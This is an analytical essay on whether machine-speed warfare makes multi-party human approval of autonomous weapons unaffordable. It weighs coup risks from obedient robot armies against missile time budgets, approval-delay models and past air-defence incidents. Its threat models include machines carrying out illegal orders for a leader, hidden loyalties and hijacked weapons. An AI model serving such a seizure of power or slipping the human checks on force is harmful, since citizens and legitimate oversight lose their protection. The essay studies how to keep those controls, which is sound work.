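# Machine-speed warfare and the case against requiring many human approvals for force

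## What multi-party approval is for, and the argument that war makes it unaffordable

Multi-party approval is a rule that an armed force may attack only after several people who do not answer to one another have agreed. Researchers have proposed such rules for armies that consist largely of machines. The aim is to prevent a domestic seizure of power, in which one person or a small group takes over a state through control of its armed force. The approvers hold a distributed veto, meaning that any one of them can block a use of force. The main argument against such rules is the speed objection. Missiles and drone swarms leave little time to decide, so a state that waits for several people to agree may lose to a foreign rival whose weapons do not need human approval.

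### The check that soldiers provide

Human armies already contain a rough version of this veto. An order to surround a parliament passes through officers to soldiers, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation matters because coups often succeed by looking inevitable, and an officer who would join a winning coup may well stay out of one he expects to fail.

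The check has often failed. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Plotters have never needed the whole army, but they have had to persuade part of it to join them.

Machines that replace soldiers would remove that need. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when they conflict. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out an illegal order that a human unit might have refused. Davidson and his co-authors are describing machines much more capable than those of April 2025. The danger depends on armies deploying such machines widely, but not on armies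 automating completely, because a few battalions' worth of obedient machines could be enough to seize power, as a few battalions of soldiers have been in the past.

### Two ways to spread control

Forethought argues that no one person should control too many fully autonomous weapons, and it offers two designs for limiting that control. In the first, large groups of weapons may act as a coordinated force, but several people must approve their orders before they take effect. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. The second design keeps the ordinary chain of command and gives each lower-ranking officer a small group of weapons. A general who wanted to move a large force would have to go through those officers, much as generals do now.

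If everyone must approve an operation, one refusal halts it. If many officers each hold a share of the weapons instead, an officer who refuses withholds only his own share, and the general can carry on with the others. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, so dividing the weapons protects a state only if the shares are small and enough officers refuse. Because the officers answer to the same superior, this arrangement is also not multi-party approval in the strict sense.

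Forethought presents all this as preliminary. The proposal doesn't specify how many people must approve, how soon they must answer, or what happens if one of them is dead or out of contact. It also addresses only one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes, a command structure in which the machines obey one leader. Approvals would do little against weapons with a hidden loyalty to someone else, a hacker who takes control of them, or a private army built in secret. Forethought recommends several independent suppliers and a hard-coded off-switch to guard against hidden loyalties, and it raises the possibility of a ban on using autonomous weapons against citizens.

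Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raises a similar worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" will let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that oversight may have to involve branches of government other than the executive, though he does not say how. In late February 2026, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he raised the possibility of one person or a small group controlling ten million drones, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no".

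In the essay, Amodei argues that democracies must match and outclass autocracies militarily, and he told CBS News that the United States may at some point need a fleet of such weapons because its adversaries will have one. He was then in open dispute with the Pentagon over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, so he had a position to defend, but this concession went against it. The speed objection starts from the same concession.

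### What the approvers would be approving

How long multi-party approval takes depends on what is being approved. Suppose a state is fighting to keep a strait open. Starting the war commits the whole country, and in many democracies a legislature already has a say in it. A campaign is a set of operations with a common aim over weeks or months, such as destroying the missile batteries along the far coast. A mission is narrower, such as sending forty drones tonight against the launchers around one harbour. An engagement is a single attack on a single target, such as one drone against one launcher.

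Forethought's approval design applies to the upper part of this range. It covers orders to large groups of weapons, which are missions or campaigns, and changes in strategic objectives, which are at least new campaigns. It does not require several people to agree to each shot.

The usual terms for autonomous weapons, by contrast, describe only the engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full automation, the machine selects and attacks targets without anyone approving or supervising each engagement.

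Even then, people may have made many of the decisions beforehand. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, contains a scale of autonomy on which Level 4 machines select and carry out actions by themselves within defined missions. At that level, people exercise their authority earlier, when they design the system and authorise its use. At Level 5, machines direct themselves across complex environments, and strategic oversight is also absent when they act.

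The two sets of terms describe different things, and confusion follows when they are treated as the same. A swarm may be fully automated in each engagement even though five independent people had to approve its mission. An officer who personally confirms every shot of a vast drone force is a human in the loop, but he is also the person whom multi-party approval exists to restrain. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explains that US policy and law essentially require human responsibility and accountability for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. One responsible human would seem to satisfy that requirement without any multi-party approval.

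### The speed objection

Someone who presses the speed objection can grant everything above about coups. The argument then runs:

1. **Automation.** Rival states will automate their forces fully.
2. **Delay.** Multi-party approval adds delay that a fully automated rival does not have.
3. **Defeat.** In a war against such a rival, the delay loses battles, and in the end the war.
4. **Comparison.** Defeat is worse than the danger that multi-party approval guards against.
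5. **Conclusion.** A state with such rivals should therefore not adopt the rule, or should drop it.

People who want restraint concede much of the automation premise. Forethought expects military competition to drive deployment, and expects officials under pressure to dismiss coup risk as speculative. Cyber operations also provide some evidence for the premise. West Point's Modern War Institute describes an attack that went from finding weaknesses to harvesting passwords faster than any human team could manage, though people still stepped in at a handful of decision points.

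The delay premise relies on two terms. The time budget of a decision is the time between detecting a threat or target and the last moment at which acting still helps. A machine-speed decision is one that must come faster than a person can assess the case and answer, usually within seconds. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports an example that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave in March 2026, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and a human operator may be unable to tell by eye what he is aiming at. A defence official described a similar exchange about an intercontinental missile to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), with a decision time of minutes and seconds. Both cases are hypothetical. Both also involve shooting down an incoming missile, which is the reason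 Michael gave for calling an autonomous response low-risk.

Advocates of human control also accept part of this premise. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to set a minimum window of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. This is a far smaller demand than agreement among several people, yet the proposal still allows commanders a waiver and exempts time-critical defensive systems.

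Michael argues that exceptions would not solve the problem. When he put his scenarios to Anthropic, the company offered an exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. He said on the *All-In* podcast, which SecurityWeek cites, that this could not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. He was objecting to a supplier's contract, but the same objection applies to a law with a list of exemptions. He also worried about refusals. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him asking what would happen if a software guardrail triggered a refusal in the middle of an operation and left American troops at risk. A human approver who said no at the wrong moment, or could not be reached, would raise the same fear, and a faster procedure would not remove it.

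The fullest recent statement of the objection is an opinion essay that The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, published in May 2026. It relies on a standard model of combat decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The essay argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. It argues that a rival who lets the machine decide would be orders of magnitude faster. The essay is about a single human reviewer, so its argument applies even more strongly to a rule that requires several.

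The evidence comes mainly from cyber operations. The essay cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028. If a defender's software writes a repair and then queues it for human review, the attack may arrive first.

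These figures measure how fast attackers exploit known flaws. They do not show how fast a fleet can cross a strait, or how much an hour's delay harms an army. Repairing one's own network is also hardly a use of force. The essay describes itself as "not a blanket case for autonomy", says people should keep most decisions in planning, intelligence and logistics, and treats lethal attacks as the harder case. It calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects. Yet it asserts that full human control against a machine-speed adversary guarantees defeat, but it offers no evidence of this for physical combat.

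Another argument in The Cipher Brief, if correct, weakens the case for multi-party approval even when there is time for it. A reviewer who cannot check the machine's reasoning ends up merely signing, which adds delay without adding safety. The essay's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated target lists in Gaza. According to press reports it cites, operators under pressure approved targets that they could not meaningfully verify. This is a serious concern about targeting errors but less clearly one about coups, because an approver who cannot tell whether a building is an arms depot can probably still tell that it is in his own capital. Whether he would know even the location depends on the level at which he approves.

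On the comparison premise, the objector's best argument appeals to the rule's own purpose. Multi-party approval exists to preserve self-government, and conquest by an autocracy ends it. The objector adds that a seizure of power at home is only a possibility, and that a country that loses the war will have no approvers left to consult. But the comparison depends on how much the rule changes the odds of each disaster. Let *d* be the increase in the chance of defeat that the rule causes, *s* the reduction in the chance of a seizure of power, and *D* and *S* the harm that defeat and a seizure would do. The objection holds only if *d* × *D* exceeds *s* × *S*. It can therefore fail even if defeat would be terrible, because the rule may hardly make defeat more likely. Nobody has measured *d* or *s*.

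Later sections test the premises separately, starting with the delay premise. They compare the time that military decisions allow with the time that several approvals take. They also examine standing permission for defensive fire, advance approval of whole missions and NATO's procedures for unanimous consent, each of which might cut the delay while keeping the rule. The defeat premise depends on whether faster decisions and full automation actually win wars. The automation premise depends on how competition weakens approval rules, which wartime restraints lasted, and whether rivals could agree to keep human approval on both sides. The use of foreign threats to justify concentrating authority bears on the comparison premise, as does the option of separate rules for force at home and abroad. All four premises come up again in the question of when a state could keep several approvals while its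 rivals automate.

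## How much time military decisions allow, and how much several approvals take

The delay premise compares how long a decision can wait with how long several people take to agree on it. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, whereas a government usually takes months to go to war. A four-minute approval procedure is too slow to stop the missile but makes no practical difference to a decision about going to war.

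### Time budgets from seconds to months

The table gives rough time budgets for nine decisions. The last column marks the machine-speed decisions.

| Decision | Basis | Time budget | Machine-speed decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a sea-skimming missile | 300 to 900 m/s, first visible at 27.6 km | 92 to 31 seconds to impact | Yes at 900 m/s, borderline at 300 m/s |
| Stopping a short-range ballistic missile | 300 km range | About 4 minutes of flight, of which one destroyer's crew had 9 to 20 seconds | Yes |
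| Answering an intercontinental ballistic missile | Roughly 10,000 km range | About 30 minutes of flight | Sometimes for interception, no for retaliation |
| Stopping a slow long-range drone | 180 km/h over 450 km | 2.5 hours from launch | No |
| Stopping a drone swarm at close range | 100 km/h from 2 km away | 72 seconds for the whole swarm | Yes, if each drone needs its own decision |
| Answering a cyber intrusion | Depends on the intruder's access and aim | Seconds to days | Yes for some blocking, no for retaliation |
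| Carrying out a planned air strike | US planning cycle of about three days | Days | No, unless the target is about to move |
| Preparing for an invasion | Russian forces massed for over three months before February 2022 | Weeks to months | No |
| Starting a war | Congress authorised the Iraq war in October 2002, and the invasion began in March 2003 | Months | No |

The drone speeds and distances are round assumptions. The four minutes for a short-range missile come from the textbook formula for a projectile on a flat Earth without air, which gives the flight time as the square root of twice the range divided by the acceleration of gravity. A crew has only part of that time to respond. Jeremy Robertson commanded the US destroyer Carney in the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024, when Houthi forces in Yemen fired anti-ship ballistic missiles. In Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented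 deployment*, he puts the whole sequence at between nine and 20 seconds. The military news site Task & Purpose reports that the crew had to detect the missile and decide how to engage it in that time.

An intercontinental missile's flight is long enough for several people to talk, although confirming the launch uses some of that time, and a defence may have only a short interval in which its interceptors can reach the warhead. Retaliation doesn't have to fit into the flight time if the attacked state's weapons can survive the strike, as weapons on submarines probably can. In the last few rows the attacker picks the date, so the figures show how long preparation took, not a deadline. A planned strike on a mobile launcher can still become urgent if the launcher starts its engine.

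The threshold for machine speed depends on how fast one person can take in a situation. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains ARI's proposed five-second minimum, which comes mostly from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds cannot build even minimal awareness of the road, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. An upper limit comes from research on identifying friend and foe in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification markedly worse.

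Taking the wheel is only loosely comparable to deciding whether to kill someone. The driving studies show how long people need to notice what is happening around them, and judging whether a target is lawful presumably takes longer. ARI also cites the Patriot air-defence battery that shot down an allied Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and did not stop the mistake. If ten seconds can be too short for one trained person already at a console, several approvers elsewhere have no realistic chance of stopping such a mistake in that time.

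### A missile at the horizon

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes low flight as a way to exploit this limit and notes that terrain can also mask the approach.

A rule of thumb gives the distance at which the missile appears. It stands under the heading *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* in the US Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997). In metric units it reads:

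horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height in m + √missile height in m)

The constant is calculated for an Earth with a radius a third larger than the real one, because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly around the curve. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is 27.6 km away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 31 seconds.

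The slower missile hits 92 seconds after it crosses the horizon, close to the 90 seconds in Emil Michael's hypersonic scenario, but the crew must decide well before impact. US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi cruise missiles at eight miles (12.9 km) or farther, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. The slower missile reaches that distance 49 seconds after it crosses the horizon. An interceptor that averages 900 metres per second takes 14 seconds to get there, so to hit the missile eight miles out, the crew must launch within 35 seconds of the missile crossing the horizon.

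The ship's equipment also needs time to react. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* gives an example in which the system takes ten seconds, and a missile at the speed of sound travels 3.43 km in that time. If this ship's system also takes ten seconds, a person has about 25 seconds to approve a shot at the slower missile. The faster missile reaches the eight-mile point after 16 seconds, which leaves two seconds before launch and no time for approval. The crew must then either accept a much closer interception or let the machine fire.

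Some interceptions happen closer to the ship. In January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, an automated gun for last-ditch defence, shot it down. At 300 metres per second, the missile was five or six seconds from the hull. The official who confirmed the incident in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday* declined to say why the longer-range weapons had not stopped it, so the incident does not prove that human decisions were too slow.

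A higher radar has a farther horizon. By the same formula, a radar in an aircraft at 9,000 metres could see the 5-metre missile from 400 km away, and the slower missile would need 22 minutes to cover that distance. According to the Navy handbook, most aircraft radars lack the power to detect small targets that far away, so the real gain is smaller. A state can still give its approvers more time by placing sensors farther forward or higher up. It can also automate work that comes before the decision, such as tracking and identification, and people could use the time saved. In an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne called more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control essential for shortening a ship's reaction time, and asked for better tools for commanders to direct and monitor the whole system.

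A slow drone flying at 180 km/h takes 2.5 hours to cover 450 km. That is enough time for almost any approval procedure, but only if somebody notices the launch. If the ship's own radar is the first to detect the drone, the horizon formula applies again, and a drone flying at 100 metres appears about 60 km away, 20 minutes before it arrives.

### Waiting for several answers

To estimate how long several approvals take, suppose that each approver needs two minutes on average to see the request, consider it and answer. The results below grow or shrink in proportion to this assumed time.

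Computer engineers have worked out the mathematics of waiting for several answers, because groups of machines often have to wait for one another. *Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race* (2020), a paper on training models across many processors, derives the average wait for the *k*-th of *n* answers, assuming that response times are independent and exponentially distributed. Under an exponential distribution, someone who has been silent for a minute is as likely to answer in the next second as someone who has just received the request.

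The derivation adds up the gaps between answers. With five approvers at work, the first answer arrives on average after a fifth of the time that one person would need, or 24 seconds. Four people are then still working, so the next gap averages a quarter of two minutes, or 30 seconds. The gap after that averages a third, or 40 seconds. Three answers out of five therefore take 94 seconds on average. With *T* as the average time for one person, the general formula is:

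average wait = *T* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

| Rule | Average wait | Chance of finishing within 92 seconds | Wait that covers 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 2.0 minutes | 54% | 6.0 minutes |
| Any three of five | 1.6 minutes | 57% | 3.3 minutes |
| Three of three | 3.7 minutes | 15% | 8.2 minutes |
| Five of five | 4.6 minutes | 4% | 9.2 minutes |

On these assumptions, approvals from any three of five people arrive sooner than approval from one named person. The procedure can ignore the two slowest people, whereas a single approver who is away delays the decision. The speed objection is therefore wrong if it rests on the claim that several approvals always take longer than one. This hardly matters against a fully automated rival, which waits for no human approval, so the whole 1.6 minutes counts as delay.

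The averages also make the procedure look more reliable than it is. Three of five approvers finish within 92 seconds only about 57% of the time, so a ship that waited for them would often be hit before it fired. If only 25 seconds remain for approval, as in the slower sea-skimmer case, the chance is about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the approvers would have to answer in 15 seconds on average, which would probably require five people at consoles day and night with few other duties.

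Letting any three of five people approve an attack is faster than requiring approval from all three of three, but it gives up part of the veto that was the reason for having several approvers. Under the three-of-three rule any one approver can block an attack, whereas under the three-of-five rule it takes three refusals, and a plotter needs only three willing people out of the five.

Spare approvers do help when someone refuses or cannot be reached. With one of the five gone, three of the remaining four must approve, and the average wait rises to 2.2 minutes. With two gone, all three who remain must approve, and the average wait is 3.7 minutes. With three gone, approval is impossible.

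### When the model breaks

The exponential assumption allows an approver to answer in the first second, before he could have read anything. A simple correction adds a fixed minimum time to every answer. *Status Updates Through Multicast Networks* (2017), a paper on delays in computer networks, gives the resulting average as the minimum plus the same sum as before, applied only to the variable part. Suppose each approver needs one minute to read the request and then, on average, another minute to answer. The average for one person is still two minutes, but any three of five now take 1.8 minutes on average, and three of three take 2.8. The chance that any three of five finish within 92 seconds falls from 57% to 34%. If reading alone takes 92 seconds, the chance is zero no matter how many spare approvers the state appoints.

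Deliberation adds further to the wait. An approver may want to know what a colleague thinks, or two of them may put the same question to the intelligence staff and both wait for the reply. If three approvers answer one after another and each takes two minutes, approval takes six minutes. Approvers who copy the first answer would be faster, but the state would then have only one person's judgement.

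The assumption that approvers become unavailable independently of one another is an even bigger problem. Five approvers in one capital are normally all asleep at three in the morning. Jamming can cut them all off at once, and an enemy who knows that the army cannot shoot without them has a reason to attack them first. Suppose each of five people is out of reach 10% of the time. If the causes are separate, at least three are available more than 99% of the time. If all five are out of reach only when a shared communications link fails, at least three are available 90% of the time, and adding more approvers on the same link would not raise that figure.

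A state can reduce this weakness by spreading its approvers across different cities, shifts and communications links, and by naming deputies in advance. But both remedies give a plotter more people and equipment to subvert, and if a deputy takes over whenever an approver's link fails, a plotter has a reason to make it fail.

### Many targets at once

Even quick approvals run out when the targets are numerous. Imagine 60 drones that reach a base over 120 seconds, with a person who must approve each shot and needs ten seconds to do it. The shots require 600 seconds of attention, so the base needs five operators who work without a pause. In general:

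operators needed = targets × seconds per approval × approvals per target ÷ seconds available

Requiring three approvals for each drone raises the number of people needed to 15. If any three of five people can approve, and all five receive every request because nobody knows who will answer first, the number is 25. Both figures are minimums that assume the drones arrive at even intervals. If all 60 appear together, requests queue up, and the approvers reach the last ones after those drones have already hit. The approvers must also be independent of one another, and a base is unlikely to have 15 such people.

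If people approve the defence against the whole swarm at once, the time needed no longer grows with the number of drones. Three people answering separately and at the same time might then need little more than ten seconds, or none if they had given permission before the drones appeared. They would be approving a class of targets within limits, and the machine would pick the individual drones.

Some attacks are more spread out. According to Task & Purpose, the Houthis fired twelve one-way attack drones and two land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one weapon every 43 minutes. A handful of approvers could have kept pace with that average, though perhaps not with several weapons arriving together. An attacker who knew that each defensive shot needed three approvals would have a reason to fire all its weapons at once.

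### How fast cyber attacks move

The Cipher Brief takes its figures on cyber attacks from the Zero Day Clock. It does not give the number of flaws behind each average, the spread of the times, or the tracker's method for counting flaws that attackers exploit before anyone discloses them. The fall from a year to a day remains an industry group's claim until someone checks the figures against the underlying records. The tracker's one-hour figure for later in 2026 and the one-minute figure are both forecasts.

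An average is also a poor measure for this purpose. If attackers exploit nine flaws on the day of disclosure and a tenth after 300 days, the average is 30 days, but a defender who took a month to repair each flaw would be too late for nine of the ten. The measure can also exaggerate the danger, because it leaves out flaws that nobody exploits.

Better figures would still measure the wrong interval, because the time available to respond to an intrusion runs from the alarm until the intruder has copied or destroyed what they came for. That may be seconds for a program that erases disks and weeks for a spy who moves quietly through a network.

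Whether multi-party approval is workable depends more on the kind of response than on the speed of the attack. The rule would not cover repairing one's own network or disconnecting an infected machine, so software could do either immediately. Breaking into a foreign network to disable the attacker's servers might well count as force, but the defender can usually contain the damage at home, so such a counter-attack can wait for hours or days. The hard case is an attack that the defender can stop only by disabling a computer abroad, because three approvers who each take two minutes to answer would probably be too slow.

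Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, list automated responses to cyber attacks among the ways a state could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine. Requiring several independent approvers for a counter-attack would protect against this danger.

### Whether AI advice could speed up decisions to start a war

Governments now take weeks or months to go to war, and an approval rule adds little to that time. The objection would become stronger if AI made these decisions much faster. Erskine and Miller consider this possibility in their introduction to a set of articles on AI and the decision to fight. Besides automated self-defence, they discuss systems that predict an adversary's moves or recommend a course of action while people still make the final choice. They call more direct use of existing AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", and cite reports that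 contractors have already tested systems for anticipating military aggression. But they concede that their proposal is speculative.

How much time AI saves depends on which part of the work is slow. AI can speed up intelligence analysis and the comparison of options, but it cannot make a troopship sail faster or persuade a reluctant parliament. Suppose a government takes 150 days to go to war and spends 30 of them waiting for analysis. If AI does that analysis in a tenth of the time, the total falls to 123 days, which would still leave ample time for an approval procedure that takes a few days.

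Faster analysis could even help the approvers. If an assessment arrives in an hour instead of a week and the deadline doesn't change, they gain nearly a week to question it. But leaders may prefer to act sooner, which is closer to what Erskine and Miller fear. They expect faster decision cycles to weaken human oversight, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer recommends.

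AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide by making their forces more vulnerable. Some states move their missiles around so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them. Constant surveillance and rapid analysis could make those missiles easier to find, and a leader who expects to lose them may feel that he must fire first. According to the same introduction, AI is unlikely in the foreseeable future to create weaknesses large enough to invite a disarming strike, but uncertainty about those weaknesses could be destabilising. A leader under that pressure might have to make a decision in hours that would otherwise have taken weeks. The United States already does not require several people to approve the use of nuclear weapons, because the president alone can order it.

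AI advice may slow some decisions. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, several of which cooperate badly, and Erskine and Miller think different organisations would probably build their own systems. A president could then receive conflicting recommendations during a crisis. Resolving the conflict would take time, but having separate assessments might help multi-party approval. Approvers who all read the same machine's assessment can be misled by the same errors, so their answers are no more independent than those of five people on one communications link. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they used separate assessments.

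Renic, in one of the articles in the collection, argues that such systems keep decision-makers from acquiring the moral and political wisdom that choices about war require. Vold is more hopeful and suggests that the systems could narrow the options and make up for human fatigue. If she is right, approvers might answer sooner without judging worse.

Automated self-defence could remove the months. Deeks, another contributor, imagines a clash between underwater vehicles that escalates into war partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot. No legislature or panel of approvers would have had a chance to vote. In that case, the decision to start a war would take only the few seconds in which the vehicle returns fire. Approvers could influence it only beforehand, when they decide what the vehicle may shoot at and where it may go.

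## Defences that fire in seconds under standing permission

Navies have let machines fire in self-defence for more than forty years, within limits that people set beforehand. A defensive exemption would allow this practice under a multi-party approval rule. The approvers would agree once that a defence may shoot at incoming weapons within those limits, and the crew would not have to ask again before each shot.

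### From radar contact to launch

Aegis is the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, including the Carney and the Gravely. Its radar panels scan the sky on all sides of the ship. When several echoes fit the path of one moving object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, height, speed and course.

The system then classifies the track. The ship transmits a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly military aircraft answers automatically with a secret code, and an airliner answers with a civil one. A missile does not answer, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, so the system also uses the object's speed, height, course and any radar signals it emits.

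Next, the computer ranks the threats, largely by how soon each could hit the ship. A missile 20 km away travelling at 900 metres per second would arrive in 22 seconds, so it ranks above one 10 km away that is travelling at 300 metres per second and would take 33 seconds.

The next step depends on rules the crew entered earlier. The real values are secret, but a rule might cover any object that approaches the ship below a certain height, above a certain speed and without a friendly IFF reply. In the most automatic mode, Aegis launches an interceptor at whatever fits the rule. In slower modes, it recommends a shot and waits for a person to order it. The crew can cancel an engagement or turn a switch that blocks every launch.

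Phalanx, the gun that saved the Gravely, is simpler. It has its own radar and makes no IFF check. It tests whether an object is coming closer, whether its speed lies within set limits, and whether it could still turn sharply enough to hit the ship. If the object passes all three tests and the crew has selected automatic fire, the gun shoots about 75 rounds a second and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. It reaches roughly 1.5 km, so a fast missile within range is only seconds away. A sailor has time to press the hold-fire button but can hardly judge whether he should. The useful human decisions come earlier, such as switching off automatic fire before a friendly helicopter lands. Even then, the gun can fire at the wrong object. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and some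 rounds hit the Missouri.

Patriot, a truck-mounted US system, protects a much larger area on land against both aircraft and ballistic missiles. It also has automatic and semi-automatic modes, but it often works in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Israel's Iron Dome has an easier task because most of its targets are unguided rockets, so its computer can predict where each one will land and ignore those heading for open ground. People in the border town of Sderot have about 15 seconds to reach shelter, which shows how little time the crew has. But nobody is aboard a rocket, and a mistaken launch usually wastes only an interceptor.

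### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner on the captain's own order, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing and answering with a civil code. But the crew told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards him. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment pointed there. The inquiry blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted data to fit the attack they expected. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*,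 links the failure to poor preparation for ambiguous conditions.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Getting replies from all of three approvers who each needed two minutes on average would have taken almost exactly as long. It is doubtful that they would have saved the airliner. The captain radioed his intention to his superior's headquarters, which agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first, but headquarters was relying on the same mistaken description. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides and had his own radar picture, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft no threat. An extra approver would have helped only if he had a source of information like Carlson's and a way to be heard in time.

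The case also weakens the assumption that a human decision is the safe choice. An automatic rule limited to objects that fly like missiles would probably not have fired on a climbing airliner.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence.

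The British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace, and their training had not taught them to look for false alarms. The board put the time for the decision at about one minute, compared with the ten seconds that ARI gives. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

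Ten days later a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the air, and that crews followed a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. That procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000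 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false.

The board recommended giving operators more control, but the crew that shot down the Tornado could already have held fire. They lacked any independent reason to doubt the label on the screen. Kreps suggests that high-confidence identifications might authorise immediate action while medium-confidence ones go to a person. That would not help when the machine gives a wrong identification high confidence, unless somebody had first tested its confidence scores against airspace as crowded as Kuwait's.

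### What Directive 3000.09 exempts

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. As Human Rights Watch (2023) notes, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so it does not apply to automatic counter-attacks on foreign networks.

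Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require both approvals again.

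This resembles multi-party approval, but all of these officials serve under the same defence secretary and president. They also approve a type of weapon and have no part in later decisions to use it.

Defences are exempt from this senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. They must also be used for local defence of installations, vehicles or ships with people present, against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders could handle one by one. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify them beyond the exemption.

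The exemption from senior review has grown since 2012. The Department of Defense's 2012 text covered only the static defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2023 text adds the defence of uncrewed vehicles and networked defence, in which the weapon need not be at the base it protects. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog, because a system that protects the robot from hostile equipment no longer needs senior review.

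American officers have also misread the policy as stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office saying in 2021 that a person had to authorise each engagement. The policy contained no such rule, and according to War on the Rocks, it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

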